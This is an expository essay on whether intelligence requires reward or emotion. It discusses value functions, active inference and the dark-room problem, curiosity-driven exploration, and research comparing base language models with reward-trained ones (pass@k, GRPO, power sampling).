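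Fear prepares the whole animal at once, which a scheduler's value function would not do even if it were a good one, because it only produces a number. The mice on caffeine showed that an animal can know where the food is and still fail to use that knowledge at a junction. An engineer would have to connect the number to the rest of the system, for example by making the program learn faster and stop exploring when something valuable is at risk. Someone might reasonably call those settings emotions in the functional sense, though they wouldn't have to resemble human ones. The argument from limited time doesn't imply that the machine would feel them.

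### Emotion as a value function

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, made a similar comparison in Dwarkesh Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*. He recalled reading about a man who stopped feeling emotion after a brain injury. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to decide which socks to wear and made very bad financial decisions. Asked what the equivalent of emotion would be in machine learning, Sutskever said, "It should be some kind of a value function thing."

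Like temporal-difference learning, a value function lets a program learn before it gets its final score. A chess player who carelessly loses a piece doesn't need to finish the game to know that the move was a mistake. A program that gives up on a line of argument after a thousand steps can likewise learn at once not to try it again.

Sutskever suggests that evolution built emotions into the human value function. He thinks they are useful in a wide range of situations, including ones our ancestors never met, because they are fairly simple. But they can mislead people, as hunger does when food is plentiful.

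*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether the man had lost all emotion and whether his injury had affected only emotion. Both are good questions about Damasio's patients too. Elliot still had brief, rare outbursts of anger, and it is hard to be sure that his injury spared all of his reasoning.

The comparison explains why someone without normal emotions might fail to abandon a bad plan early. It explains less well why Elliot didn't learn from how his plans turned out. A program without a value function still learns from its final score. Elliot's bankruptcy, lost jobs and divorce apparently did little to change his later choices, so he seems to have lost more than the ability to learn before a plan has run its course.

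Later in the interview, Sutskever says that anything a system can do with a value function it can also do without one, only more slowly. If so, a value function isn't strictly necessary for intelligence. The slowness matters more when the learner has fewer chances to try again. A program can play a million games of chess and learn from the results alone, but a person chooses a career or a spouse only a few times, and needs some idea of whether a choice is going badly before it has gone completely wrong.

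Patel also asked whether a language model could learn something like a value function just by predicting text. Sutskever thought it might, but that this wasn't obvious. Human writing is full of regret, praise and advice, so a model that predicts it well has to learn a lot about how people evaluate their choices. But Elliot also knew a lot about this and still chose badly, even though he could explain in detail what a sensible person would do.

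## Agents whose only aim is to predict

Elliot could say where his choices would lead, so Damasio concluded that Elliot had lost something other than the ability to predict. Karl Friston doubts that a mind needs anything besides prediction. He thinks that a creature that only tries to keep its sensations in line with its predictions will also eat, explore and avoid danger. Other researchers, also trying to derive motivation from prediction, have built programs that instead seek out whatever they predict badly.

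### Predictions that make themselves true

If the animal at the fork predicts food on the right and gets a shock there, it can correct its model. Predictions about its own movements are harder to correct. Suppose its muscles carry out whatever movement it predicts. Whether it predicts "I will turn left" or "I will turn right", it makes that turn, and the prediction error x − x̂ is zero. A learning rule that keeps accurate predictions and discards inaccurate ones would keep both, even though one turn leads to food and the other to a shock.

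Byrnes raised this problem in 2021 with the prediction "I will move my arm", which comes true if the system making it controls the arm. He pictures the neocortex as a large collection of small predictive models that gain influence when their predictions are correct and when they lead to reward. Without reward, only accuracy could determine which models gain influence, and accuracy doesn't distinguish between self-fulfilling predictions.

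Thinking has the same problem. "When I get stuck on a proof, I try a simpler case" comes true for anyone who acts on it, and so does "when I get stuck on a proof, I stare out of the window", so accuracy doesn't directly favour the better habit. Byrnes is sceptical about doing without reward, though he doesn't rule it out. He thinks a system without it could answer questions whose answers simply come to mind, but would struggle to learn how to break up a hard problem or give up on a dead end. Accuracy might favour good habits of thought indirectly, since they produce more accurate predictions in the end, but the system would then have to trace an accurate answer back to the thoughts that produced it and repeat them, which amounts to using accuracy as a reward.

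Accuracy does favour one action over another when the results of one are easier to predict. Information theory measures how surprising an outcome is with the formula

surprise = −ln P(outcome)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A certain outcome has a surprise of 0, an outcome with a probability of 1 in 2 has 0.69, and one with a probability of 1 in 100 has 4.6. Suppose that the left branch now has food on only three trips out of four, while the right branch still gives a shock every time. The average surprise is 0.56 on the left and 0 on the right. An animal that cared only about minimising surprise would choose the shock.

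### The dark room

An animal could avoid almost all surprise by staying in a dark, silent room. Real animals don't do this, which critics of theories like Friston's call the dark-room problem. The mathematician David Mumford described a similar state in 1992, though not as an objection. He thought the cortex strives for perfect prediction and compared this to Nirvana, as Klein (2018) notes in *What do predictive coders want?*

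*The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) takes up Klein's point that hunger in a dark room is very easy to predict, since it gets steadily worse until the animal dies. An animal that predicts this correctly has no prediction error to reduce. A theory in which animals aim only to reduce prediction error therefore still has to explain why hunger would make the animal get up and look for food.

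Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) debate the issue as a conversation in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*. Friston answers that surprise always depends on a model, and he counts an organism's body and inherited wiring as part of its model. A dark room offers little variety, but it still surprises an animal whose body and wiring lead it to expect food, warmth and movement. Suppose such an animal expects to be hungry in the dark only 1% of the time. Its surprise is 4.6 when it is there and about 0.01 when it is elsewhere, so it leaves. An animal that evolved in caves might have the opposite expectations and stay.

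The formula is the same as before, but P now means something different. At the fork, P was based on the animal's experience of each branch. If P(dark) were also based on experience, someone locked in a dark room for a month would find it less surprising every day, and might have no reason to leave when the door opened. Friston's answer therefore works only if some expectations persist despite contrary evidence.

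Thornton worries that the theory can then accommodate almost any behaviour. He imagines four robot cameras at a football match that all minimise surprise and all have a pink blob in the corner of their picture. The first expects images to consist of blobs, so it does nothing. The second tries to get a sharper view of the blob's edge and crashes into a barrier. The third expects every surface to have a texture, and wanders around the stadium until it finds a tartan flag. The fourth understands football, recognises the blob as a pink elephant on the pitch, and flees.

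Friston replies that only one design will have the lowest surprise over time in a given environment, and that evolution or a designer would select it. This is doubtful for the cameras, because a designer who wanted good footage would scrap a robot that did nothing, however low its surprise. Clark objects that the theory doesn't specify the job on which to compare the robots. Friston answers that the job is to minimise free energy, a quantity that an agent can calculate and that is never smaller than its surprise. *The Problems with Prediction* lists several separate worries under the name of the dark room, including this one, which it frames as whether the theory can specify which environment an organism's actions should lead it to.

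### Food and information at the fork

In Friston's account of behaviour, called active inference, an agent can reduce a mismatch between prediction and sensation by changing the prediction, which is perception, or by changing the world, which is action. When someone reaches for a cup, for example, the brain predicts the sensations of a hand already at the cup, and reflexes move the arm until the sensations match the prediction.

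Exploration was a weak point in early versions of the theory. *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* suggested that an agent could search its surroundings at random. Later versions have the agent look ahead and choose the action with the lowest expected free energy. Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences*, a 2020 reply to Sun and Firestone, explain that this quantity has one part for fulfilling the agent's prior expectations and another for gaining information. A common way to write it is

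G = −E[ln P(o)] − information gain

Here o is an outcome and P(o) is how strongly the agent expects it in advance. In this theory, P(o) also expresses how much the agent prefers that outcome. E is the average over the action's possible outcomes. Information gain measures how much the agent expects the outcome to change its beliefs about the world.

Suppose the animal knows the left branch well and finds food there on three trips out of four. It has never tried the right branch, which is equally likely to always have food or never have it. The animal's preferences put 80% on finding food and 20% on finding nothing, and ln 0.8 is −0.22 and ln 0.2 is −1.61. On the left, the first part of G is 0.75 × 0.22 + 0.25 × 1.61, or 0.57, and the animal has nothing to learn, so G stays at 0.57. On the right, the first part is 0.5 × 0.22 + 0.5 × 1.61, or 0.92. But a single visit would show which kind of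 branch it is, and subtracting the value of that information, ln 2 or 0.69, brings G down to about 0.22.

The animal therefore tries the right branch first. If it finds food, it keeps going there. If it finds nothing, G on the right rises to 1.61 and it returns to the left. The result changes with the strength of the preference:

| Preference for food | G on the left | G on the right | First choice |
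|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.00 | Right |
| 80% | 0.57 | 0.22 | Right |
| 99% | 1.16 | 1.61 | Left |

An animal with a 99% preference for food needs it too badly to risk an unknown branch. An animal with a 50% preference doesn't care whether it eats. It inspects the right branch once out of curiosity, and then has no reason to prefer either branch. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* makes a similar point more generally. Minimising free energy only fits the agent's model to the world unless the agent has preferences, in which case it also gets the agent what it prefers.

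Different versions of the formula can lead to different actions. In *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2013), the agent chooses actions whose likely outcomes match its preferred outcomes as closely as possible. With an 80% preference for food, a 75% chance of food has a mismatch of only 0.007. The right branch has a mismatch of 0.22, so the animal goes left. A branch with guaranteed food would also have a mismatch of 0.22, so the animal would, oddly, prefer a 75% chance of food to a certainty of it. A preference close to 100% avoids this problem. Seth and colleagues say that experiments can distinguish between versions.

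Seth and colleagues argue that an agent has to seek surprises now to avoid larger ones later, so the information term gives it a reason to leave the dark room. This is a good answer for an animal that doesn't know its surroundings. In their rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone ask how far ahead the agent should look, since planning for a day and planning for a lifetime could lead to different choices. They add that people replay songs they know by heart, and that a terminally ill patient may take an exciting trip with little time left to use anything learned on it. The formula would have to explain these choices mostly through the preference term.

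### Drives under another name

The percentages in the table do the work that +1 and −1 did at the original fork. Schwartenbeck and colleagues make the connection explicit by defining the utility of an outcome as ln P(o). The conversion also works in the other direction:

P(o) = e^r(o) / (sum of e^r over all outcomes)

If getting food has a reward r of 1 and getting no food has a reward of 0, the preferences become 73% and 27%. A programmer could rewrite any finite list of rewards as expectations in this way. The agent would still need the list, which it could not have learned by observing what usually happens.

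Schwartenbeck and colleagues also assume that these goal expectations are fixed and don't depend on sensory input, whereas ordinary predictions do. An animal that has found no food for a week should predict that it will find none tomorrow, but it has to keep "expecting" food strongly enough to search for it. An expectation that doesn't change with the evidence and makes an animal search for food is, for practical purposes, a drive.

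Klein (2020) has a similar complaint about predictive processing, the broader family of theories that includes Friston's. The unpublished note *Predictive Processing* describes the family's toolkit as having "no desires, no drives, no reward signals". Sun and Firestone use thirst to show why this is a problem. Someone who predicts drinking water but isn't drinking can remove the mismatch by finding water or by dropping the prediction, and dropping it is usually easier. The theory could treat the prediction as impossible to drop, but people who are fasting, on hunger strike or surrounded by unsafe water do go without drinking. Adding an exception for each case would make the prediction a description of what people do that explains little about why they do it.

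Sun and Firestone compare this to a dispute about behaviourism. B. F. Skinner proposed that people talk to themselves because they reinforce their own behaviour. Noam Chomsky replied that such an explanation is either false or flexible enough to cover anything. A theorist could likewise say that people dance because they predict they won't stand still, and give to charity because they predict they will be generous.

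The defenders' most detailed answer relies on precision, the weight the brain gives to a prediction or to evidence. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark argue in *Controlled Optimism* that a goal is a prediction with high precision, so the agent changes the world to fit it. Some bodily predictions have high precision from birth, while others gain it through habit or from other people. A hunger striker temporarily gives more weight to political expectations than to bodily ones. A child who sees herself as brilliant at maths may work hard to live up to that, but after enough bad results she revises her opinion, and the goal turns back into a belief.

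This is a plausible account of how goals can change, and it answers the objection about fasting better than a fixed rule would. But whatever sets the precision determines which predictions the agent will pursue and which it will give up, and that is a large part of what people usually mean by motivation.

Another problem, according to Yon, Heyes and Press (2020) in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, is that precision is zero-sum, so giving more weight to a prediction means giving less to the evidence against it. Suppose a hand is 30 centimetres from a cup, but the brain predicts that it is at the cup. If the prediction gets 90% of the weight and the evidence gets 10%, the brain estimates that the hand is only 3 centimetres away. The estimate is then badly wrong during the movement, when accuracy would be most useful. But people can track a moving hand and correct its path if something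 disturbs it. *Active inference and speech motor control* raises the same difficulty for speech, where a speaker has to keep track of the tongue's actual position as well as its target.

Yon and colleagues suggest solving the problem with versions of the theory that separate predictions about the world from predictions about possible actions. They would welcome this, but it would bring back a distinction between beliefs and desires that Friston and Clark want to abolish. Yon and colleagues also note that people with an addiction can crave a drug they expect not to enjoy, which is the gap between wanting and liking that Berridge studies.

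Van de Cruys and colleagues emphasise that an animal's predictions are optimistic. Even in a famine, they say, an animal expects adequate blood sugar, and this unrealistic expectation gets it to look for food. Sun and Firestone reply that nobody can call a prediction optimistic without knowing what the agent wants. Most people would find the prediction of a feast hopeful, but an ascetic would not. Some supporters of Friston's framework also dislike the word "optimistic". *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* points out that an agent that seeks out dark rooms would be optimistic in the same sense, since it too would expect to end up in its usual surroundings.

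The case of pessimistic predictions seems to me the hardest for a theory with only one kind of mental state.

Someone going out for the evening may predict that they will drink too much, and so take less cash and ask friends to watch them. If predictions worked as goals, a confident forecast of drunkenness should make the person drink more. People also foresee stock market crashes without trying to cause them. Defenders of the idea that predictions work as goals could say that the forecast has low precision as a guide to action, but they would need to explain why a person can be so sure of it.

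Van de Cruys and colleagues fairly point out that ordinary explanations can be circular too. Saying that people give to charity because they want to be charitable explains very little. They claim that once a theorist specifies an organism's body, its surroundings and its initial expectations about the states it should occupy, everything else follows from minimising error over the long term. Even if that is true, those initial expectations already contain the organism's basic preferences, which it did not get by learning to predict.

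More recent work keeps the vocabulary but gives some predictions a special status. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, call the predictions that take priority "first priors" and connect them with emotion. Software built on active inference also needs a source of preferences. AXIOM, a program that Conor Heins and colleagues described in 2025, learns simple video games within 10,000 steps. It chooses its moves by expected reward and information gain, and the reward comes from the game. The Thousand Brains Project considers Friston's principle broadly compatible with its own theory but finds such approaches often too broad for building practical systems. Monty's default drive to predict resembles the information-gain term without the preferences.

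### Emotion as a prediction about the body

Some neuroscientists apply the same idea to emotion. Anil Seth proposed in *Interoceptive Inference, Emotion, and the Embodied Self* (2013) that emotions come from the brain's predictions about the causes of signals from inside the body. For example, the brain might attribute a pounding heart to climbing stairs or to an upcoming speech, and on this view its best explanation shapes what the person feels.

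Lisa Feldman Barrett and Kyle Simmons developed a related theory in *Interoceptive Predictions in the Brain* (2015). They propose that regions at the front of the cortex, including parts of the cingulate and insula, predict what the body will need and adjust the body in advance. For example, blood pressure has to rise as someone stands up, before the brain runs short of blood. Other parts of the insula compare these predictions with signals from the body.

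If they are right, emotion is cortical prediction directed at the body, so it is a mistake to ask whether intelligence needs emotion as well as cortical prediction. However, predicting a heart rate of 150 doesn't make it good or bad. That rate is fine for a runner but alarming for someone lying in bed, because the body must stay within certain limits to survive. Those limits come from the body, though the brain can learn to predict when the body will leave them.

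The rats and children without a cortex are a problem for any version of the theory that places all emotion in the cortex, because the rats still wanted to play and most of the children smiled. A defender could reply that the brainstem also makes predictions, but that would mean giving up the claim that emotion is specifically cortical. A defender could instead say that these reactions are simpler than emotions, which would make the disagreement partly about how to define emotion.

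One way that could help to separate the views is to test whether an animal's bodily preferences change with experience. If they are learned expectations, an animal that grows up slightly short of salt should come to treat the shortage as normal. Rats valued salt as soon as they first ran short of sodium, which suggests that at least one preference is inborn. But Friston accepts inborn expectations, so this result does not show whether that preference is a prediction or a drive.

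A better test would vary what people expect and what they want independently. Experimenters could make volunteers more confident that they will give in to a temptation, without making it more tempting, and see whether they give in more often. If a single state serves as both belief and desire, they should, unless something else reduces the forecast's precision. If beliefs and desires are separate, the forecast can act as a warning and help them resist. The result might differ between bodily reactions and deliberate choices. Van de Cruys and colleagues cite evidence that a confident expectation of pain relief affects responses as far down as the spinal cord, so expecting something can sometimes bring it about.

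The evidence from patients who stopped acting unless prompted is inconclusive. KD, who responded to money again after taking levodopa, could have regained either a drive or precision in his expectations of success. Schwartenbeck and colleagues mention simulations in which changes in precision resemble the firing of dopamine neurons, so their theory could accommodate his recovery. The evidence from cultured neurons that played Pong is also inconclusive, because it is unclear how surprising the feedback was for them.

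### Rewarding surprise

A programmer can also reverse the dark-room rule and reward an agent for being wrong. Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher, proposed this in 1991. One part of his system predicts what will happen next, and another chooses actions and gets a reward when the prediction fails. The agent goes wherever its model is poor, the model improves, and the agent gets bored and moves on. In the simplest version, the reward is

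r = (x − x̂)²

The same formula with a minus sign in front would send the agent to the dark room. Prediction error alone therefore doesn't determine whether an agent should seek surprise or avoid it, and the sign has to come from a designer or from evolution.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Yuri Burda and colleagues tested this kind of curiosity in 54 environments, most of them Atari games. The programs learned without using the score, yet they scored well in many games. In Breakout, where the player uses a ball to knock out bricks, each hit leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, which is harder to predict. Losing the game brings back the familiar full wall, so curiosity favors keeping the ball in play. The researchers suggest that curiosity works well in such games partly because designers build them to lead players to new things.

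This is much more than the dark-room agent could do. Curiosity got the programs to start acting and led them to experience they could learn from. But they chose between outcomes only by how interesting those were. At the fork, a curious agent would visit the branch with the shock until it could predict the shock, and would then have no more interest in the food than in the shock. If the food came only three times out of four, the agent would prefer the branch with the food, but only because the outcome there was unpredictable.

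Random events are a trap for such an agent because it can never learn to predict them. Burda and colleagues put a television in a simulated maze and let the program change the channel at random. The television supplied endless surprise, and the program took much longer to learn to reach the end of the maze. Schmidhuber had recognised the danger in 1991 and proposed rewarding improvement in the model instead of error:

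r = old error − new error

Suppose that an agent can spend an hour on a blank wall, a television showing static, or a puzzle box:

| | Error before | Error after | Reward for error | Reward for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Static | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Puzzle box | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

For simplicity, the reward for error here equals the error at the start of the hour. An agent rewarded for error watches the static, while one rewarded for improvement opens the box. The information term in active inference has a similar advantage, because an agent that already knows the static is random expects to learn nothing from it.

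Improvement is harder to measure than error, because the agent has to estimate how well its earlier model would have done. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), Zhibo Hou and colleagues trained a second network to estimate the earlier model's error and rewarded the agent for the difference between that estimate and its current error. In a simulated maze with distracting noise, their agent explored more places than agents using other methods.

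An agent with a perfect measure of improvement could still spend days studying a carpet, as Monty could, because a carpet's pattern is learnable. An AI that doesn't act, such as Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI, could not go and study carpets, but people would have to decide what it learned from.

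## Language models before and after reward training

A base model learns to predict text that engineers choose for it, without any reward for being right or helpful. Base models still learn grammar, facts, programming and a good deal of mathematics, so they are the largest test so far of how much a system can learn by prediction alone.

Language models aren't a test of the neocortex because, unlike Monty, they have no counterpart of cortical columns and no sensors to move. If a base model learns a skill, that shows some system can learn it by prediction, but the neocortex might learn it differently. The models' training text also comes from people who had bodies, feelings and reasons for writing. A model that learns to predict letters from worried people learns something about worry, although nobody built worry into it.

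### Predicting the next token

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model gives every possible token a probability. Training then reduces the average surprise at the tokens that actually come next:

loss = −(1/T) × [ln P(y₁) + ln P(y₂ | y₁) + … + ln P(y_T | y₁ … y_T₋₁)]

Here T is the number of tokens, and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens. Suppose a text begins "The capital of France is" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 90% and "a" a probability of 5%. If the next word is "Paris", the surprise is 0.11. If it is "a", the surprise is 3.0. Researchers often report perplexity, which is e^loss. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

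The formula doesn't distinguish true statements from false ones. If most people who write about a topic make the same mistake, a model that predicts their writing well will make it too.

To generate text, a program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. A base model given a question may answer it or continue with more questions, as in an exam paper. People often put a few solved examples before the question to make an answer more likely. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, left out such examples to compare base models fairly with reward-trained ones. The base models often wrote badly formatted or nonsensical responses, but when the researchers generated enough responses to the same question, some of the responses solved difficult problems.

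### Two kinds of reward training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses and say which they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these preferences. The language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

The other kind of reward training uses problems whose answers a program can check. The reward is 1 if the final answer to a maths problem is correct, or if a piece of code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Companies use this method to train reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer.

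A common algorithm for it, called GRPO, generates several attempts at the same problem and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average:

advantage = (r − average r) / standard deviation of r

If two of eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct attempts get an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely.

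If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Reward can therefore strengthen only what the model already does at least occasionally.

### One attempt or hundreds

Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt has a 5% chance, pass@1 is 5% and pass@10 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. In practice, they generate n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate how often a random selection of k would include a correct one:

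pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With 10 attempts, 2 of them correct, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

Reward training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k for large k. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems. After reward training, it solves the first problem 60% of the time and never solves the second:

| Average over both problems | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
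|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| Reward-trained model | 30% | 50% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found the same kind of crossover in real models. These are their results, in per cent, for a base model with seven billion parameters at successive stages of GRPO training. Omni-MATH and MATH500 are sets of competition problems:

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
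|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for school students, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The reward-trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. The base model also gave high probabilities to the solutions that the reward-trained model wrote, although the researchers checked this on only two problems. They conclude that this kind of training makes a model more likely to use reasoning it already had, without giving it new reasoning.

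A model can do well on pass@k partly by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed problems the model could sometimes guess without working them out, and read the solutions to the hardest ones that remained. Of the six problems they could judge, the base model had produced at least one valid solution for five, and the reward-trained model for four. The sample is small, but coding problems gave the same pattern, and code passes its tests by luck much less often.

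The result resembles latent learning in Tolman's rats. Before the rats found food in a maze, they knew more about it than their errors showed. But they used that knowledge after finding food once, whereas these models needed hundreds of training steps.

### Better answers without reward

If reward training only makes good solutions more likely, another method might do the same without reward. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried raising the probability of each whole response to a power, usually 4, so that likely responses become much more likely relative to unlikely ones.

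Karan and Du's method, power sampling, differs from the usual way of making a model less random, which is to lower its "temperature". A low temperature favours likely tokens one at a time. Suppose a solution can open in two ways. Opening A leads to one continuation with a probability of 40%, and opening B leads to three with 20% each. With a power of 2, a low temperature weights the openings by 0.4² and 0.6², so the model picks B 69% of the time. Power sampling squares the probability of each whole response, so the weights are 0.4² and 3 × 0.2², and the model picks A 57% of the time. Power sampling can therefore favour a less common opening that leads to one likely solution.

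No computer can list every possible response, so Karan and Du approximate the result. Their program picks a random point in a draft, rewrites everything after it, and decides whether to keep the new version by comparing how probable the model finds each one. This takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary generation. The table gives the percentage of problems that one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, solved with a single final answer:

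| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval (coding) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO on maths problems | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Low temperature alone accounts for 19 of the 25 points that power sampling gained on MATH500. In the paper's most dramatic comparison, power sampling beat GRPO by 60 points on coding with another model, Phi-3.5-mini, but partly because GRPO had made that model worse at coding than it was before training. Even so, the results show that a base model's own probabilities contain useful information about which answers are right. A faster version that uses no external rewards, described in *Scalable Power Sampling*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, also matches or beats a form of GRPO.

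Results were different on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested power sampling on 2024 and 2025 AIME problems with two newer base models. On average, it did no better than always picking the most likely token, and reward training did much better than either. With the smaller model, the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%.

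Zhang and colleagues found that power sampling recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from reward training on MATH500 across three base models. Their result differs from Karan and Du's partly because they measured gains from a base model already running at a low temperature. They also limited every method to 8,192 tokens, and power sampling might do better on long solutions with different settings. For now, the claim that sampling can replace reward looks reasonable for moderately hard problems but doubtful for very hard ones.

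A likely reason is that the most probable way to continue a solution is less likely to be correct when the problem is harder. Many people can solve an easy problem, so the usual continuation is generally a good one. On a very hard problem, it may be the mistake most people make.

### Training for longer, or with a teacher

Yue and colleagues trained for only a few hundred steps, which critics think is too few. *ProRL* (2025), by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, argues that prolonged training expands what a model can solve, and Cai and colleagues cite work showing that longer training must be carefully controlled to have this effect. More steps are evidently not enough by themselves, since in Yue's table the model solved fewer Omni-MATH problems within 256 attempts the longer it trained.

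*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026) supports parts of both views. Short training mostly taught a model to format its answers properly. When the researchers restarted training after progress seemed to have stopped and continued for 2,000 steps, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, even under lenient marking that ignored the format. The model had therefore become better at reasoning too. A separate test used 29 school maths problems that a base model got wrong when it always picked the most likely token, but got right after reward training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 randomly sampled attempts.

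The choice of problems may explain much of the conflict. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports controlled experiments in which reward training gave a model new abilities only when the original training text covered the task thinly and the practice problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Competition maths, which Yue and colleagues used, does not meet the first condition because base models have already been trained on a great deal of it.

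Cai and colleagues found a way to train models on problems that are too hard for them. They first had the model attempt each problem up to 256 times to find the limit of its ability. They then chose 20 problems near that limit and had the model learn from a teacher's worked solutions before GRPO training. They repeated this procedure three times. Across five models, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5.

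The new reasoning probably came from the teacher's worked solutions. A model learns from these by predicting their tokens, so this step is still prediction, but on better text. Yue and colleagues had also found that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions could solve problems that its base model couldn't. In Cai's work, reward then made the new reasoning more reliable, though it is hard to tell how much each step contributed to the results. Neither Cai's results nor Yue's show a model learning from reward a method that no text had supplied.

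As of October 2026, the dispute has narrowed. Both sides accept that ordinary reward training mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, and several results suggest that reward can do more than this under the right conditions. Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Large commercial models may have had far more reward training, and outsiders usually can't test them at each stage of training.

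### The tokens that change

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the points in a solution where reward training makes a difference. In a method they call RL-REPLACE, they ran a base model alongside its reward-trained version. When the two models had different most likely next tokens, the researchers used the reward-trained model's token, and the base model generated all the others.

The reward-trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens. These are the results on 120 AIME problems:

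| Method | Solved per attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, with the base model's own top choice wherever the two models disagree | 14.7% |
| RL-REPLACE | 18.4% |
| Reward-trained model | 19.3% |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% |

A single word at the start gave a third of the improvement. The reward-trained model nearly always opened with "Alright, I have this problem", while the base model's openings varied widely. Zhang and colleagues describe such openings as cues from the training data, so the base model had presumably been trained on careful solutions that began this way.

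Most of the improvement came from later tokens. Some of these made the model pause after a calculation to check whether it had counted something twice, but three quarters of the replacements in the solutions the researchers examined were ordinary changes of wording. In another test, adding more pauses by rule made the answers worse. The researchers inserted "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most likely tokens. All 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong, even though the reward-trained model used the word nearly six times per response.

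With 256 attempts, RL-REPLACE solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the reward-trained model and 61.6% for the base model. The lead over the base model could be due to chance. RL-REPLACE also gave a wider variety of final answers than the reward-trained model, so some of its lead over that model may come from lucky guesses. But the reward-trained model's choices seem to be useful even outside its normal narrow style of writing. Yue's interpretation is therefore slightly too simple, because a model's own score over 256 attempts may understate what it learned from reward.

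### Strategies for thinking

Byrnes doubted that a predictor without reward could learn strategies for thinking, such as abandoning an approach that isn't working, because its prediction about its own next thought comes true whether or not the thought is useful.

Base models avoid this problem while they learn because they predict text they didn't write. If the writer of a proof got stuck and tried a simpler case, any other prediction is wrong. The model can therefore learn when people use a strategy, just as it learns when they use a comma.

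Zhang and colleagues cite several studies that found backtracking and checking in base models before any reward training. In one of these studies, Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reward-trained models mainly learn when to use such strategies.

Yue and colleagues print a base model's solution to an AIME problem about how many of a town's 900 residents own all four listed items. The model sets up an equation, gets a negative number of residents, writes that this is impossible, and starts again. Its second attempt ends in 900 = 1924, so it tries a third approach and gets 73, the correct answer. It looks very much as if the model is abandoning approaches that don't work.

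The model's first equation was correct, and it got a negative number only because it had added up the items wrongly. It abandoned the equation, then came back to much the same one and made two more errors, writing 1924 for 2024 and 805 for 905, which happened to cancel out. The base model had learned to notice an absurd result and start again, but was poor at working out what had gone wrong. The researchers had also picked this solution from 2,048 attempts at hard problems.

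Byrnes was therefore wrong if he meant that a system can't learn these strategies from prediction. His argument works better as an explanation of what happens when the model writes. Its predictions then become self-fulfilling, because the program adds whatever token it picks to the solution, whether that token begins a useful check or a pointless detour. Base models are unreliable at choosing among possible next steps, and this is where reward training helps most.

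He could also object that base models learned their strategies from the writing of people, who had learned them with the help of rewards. That is true, so the models show only that a way of thinking can be copied without reward, not that it can be discovered without it. Some base models may also have been trained on solutions written by reward-trained models, which would make them a less pure case of prediction. A cleaner test would be to train a base model only on text from before such models existed and look for the same strategies.

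### A goal, but not a body

Richard Sutton, who developed temporal-difference learning with Barto, argued in 2025 that a system without a goal is not intelligent. On this view, a base model could predict text perfectly and still lack the goal that intelligence requires.

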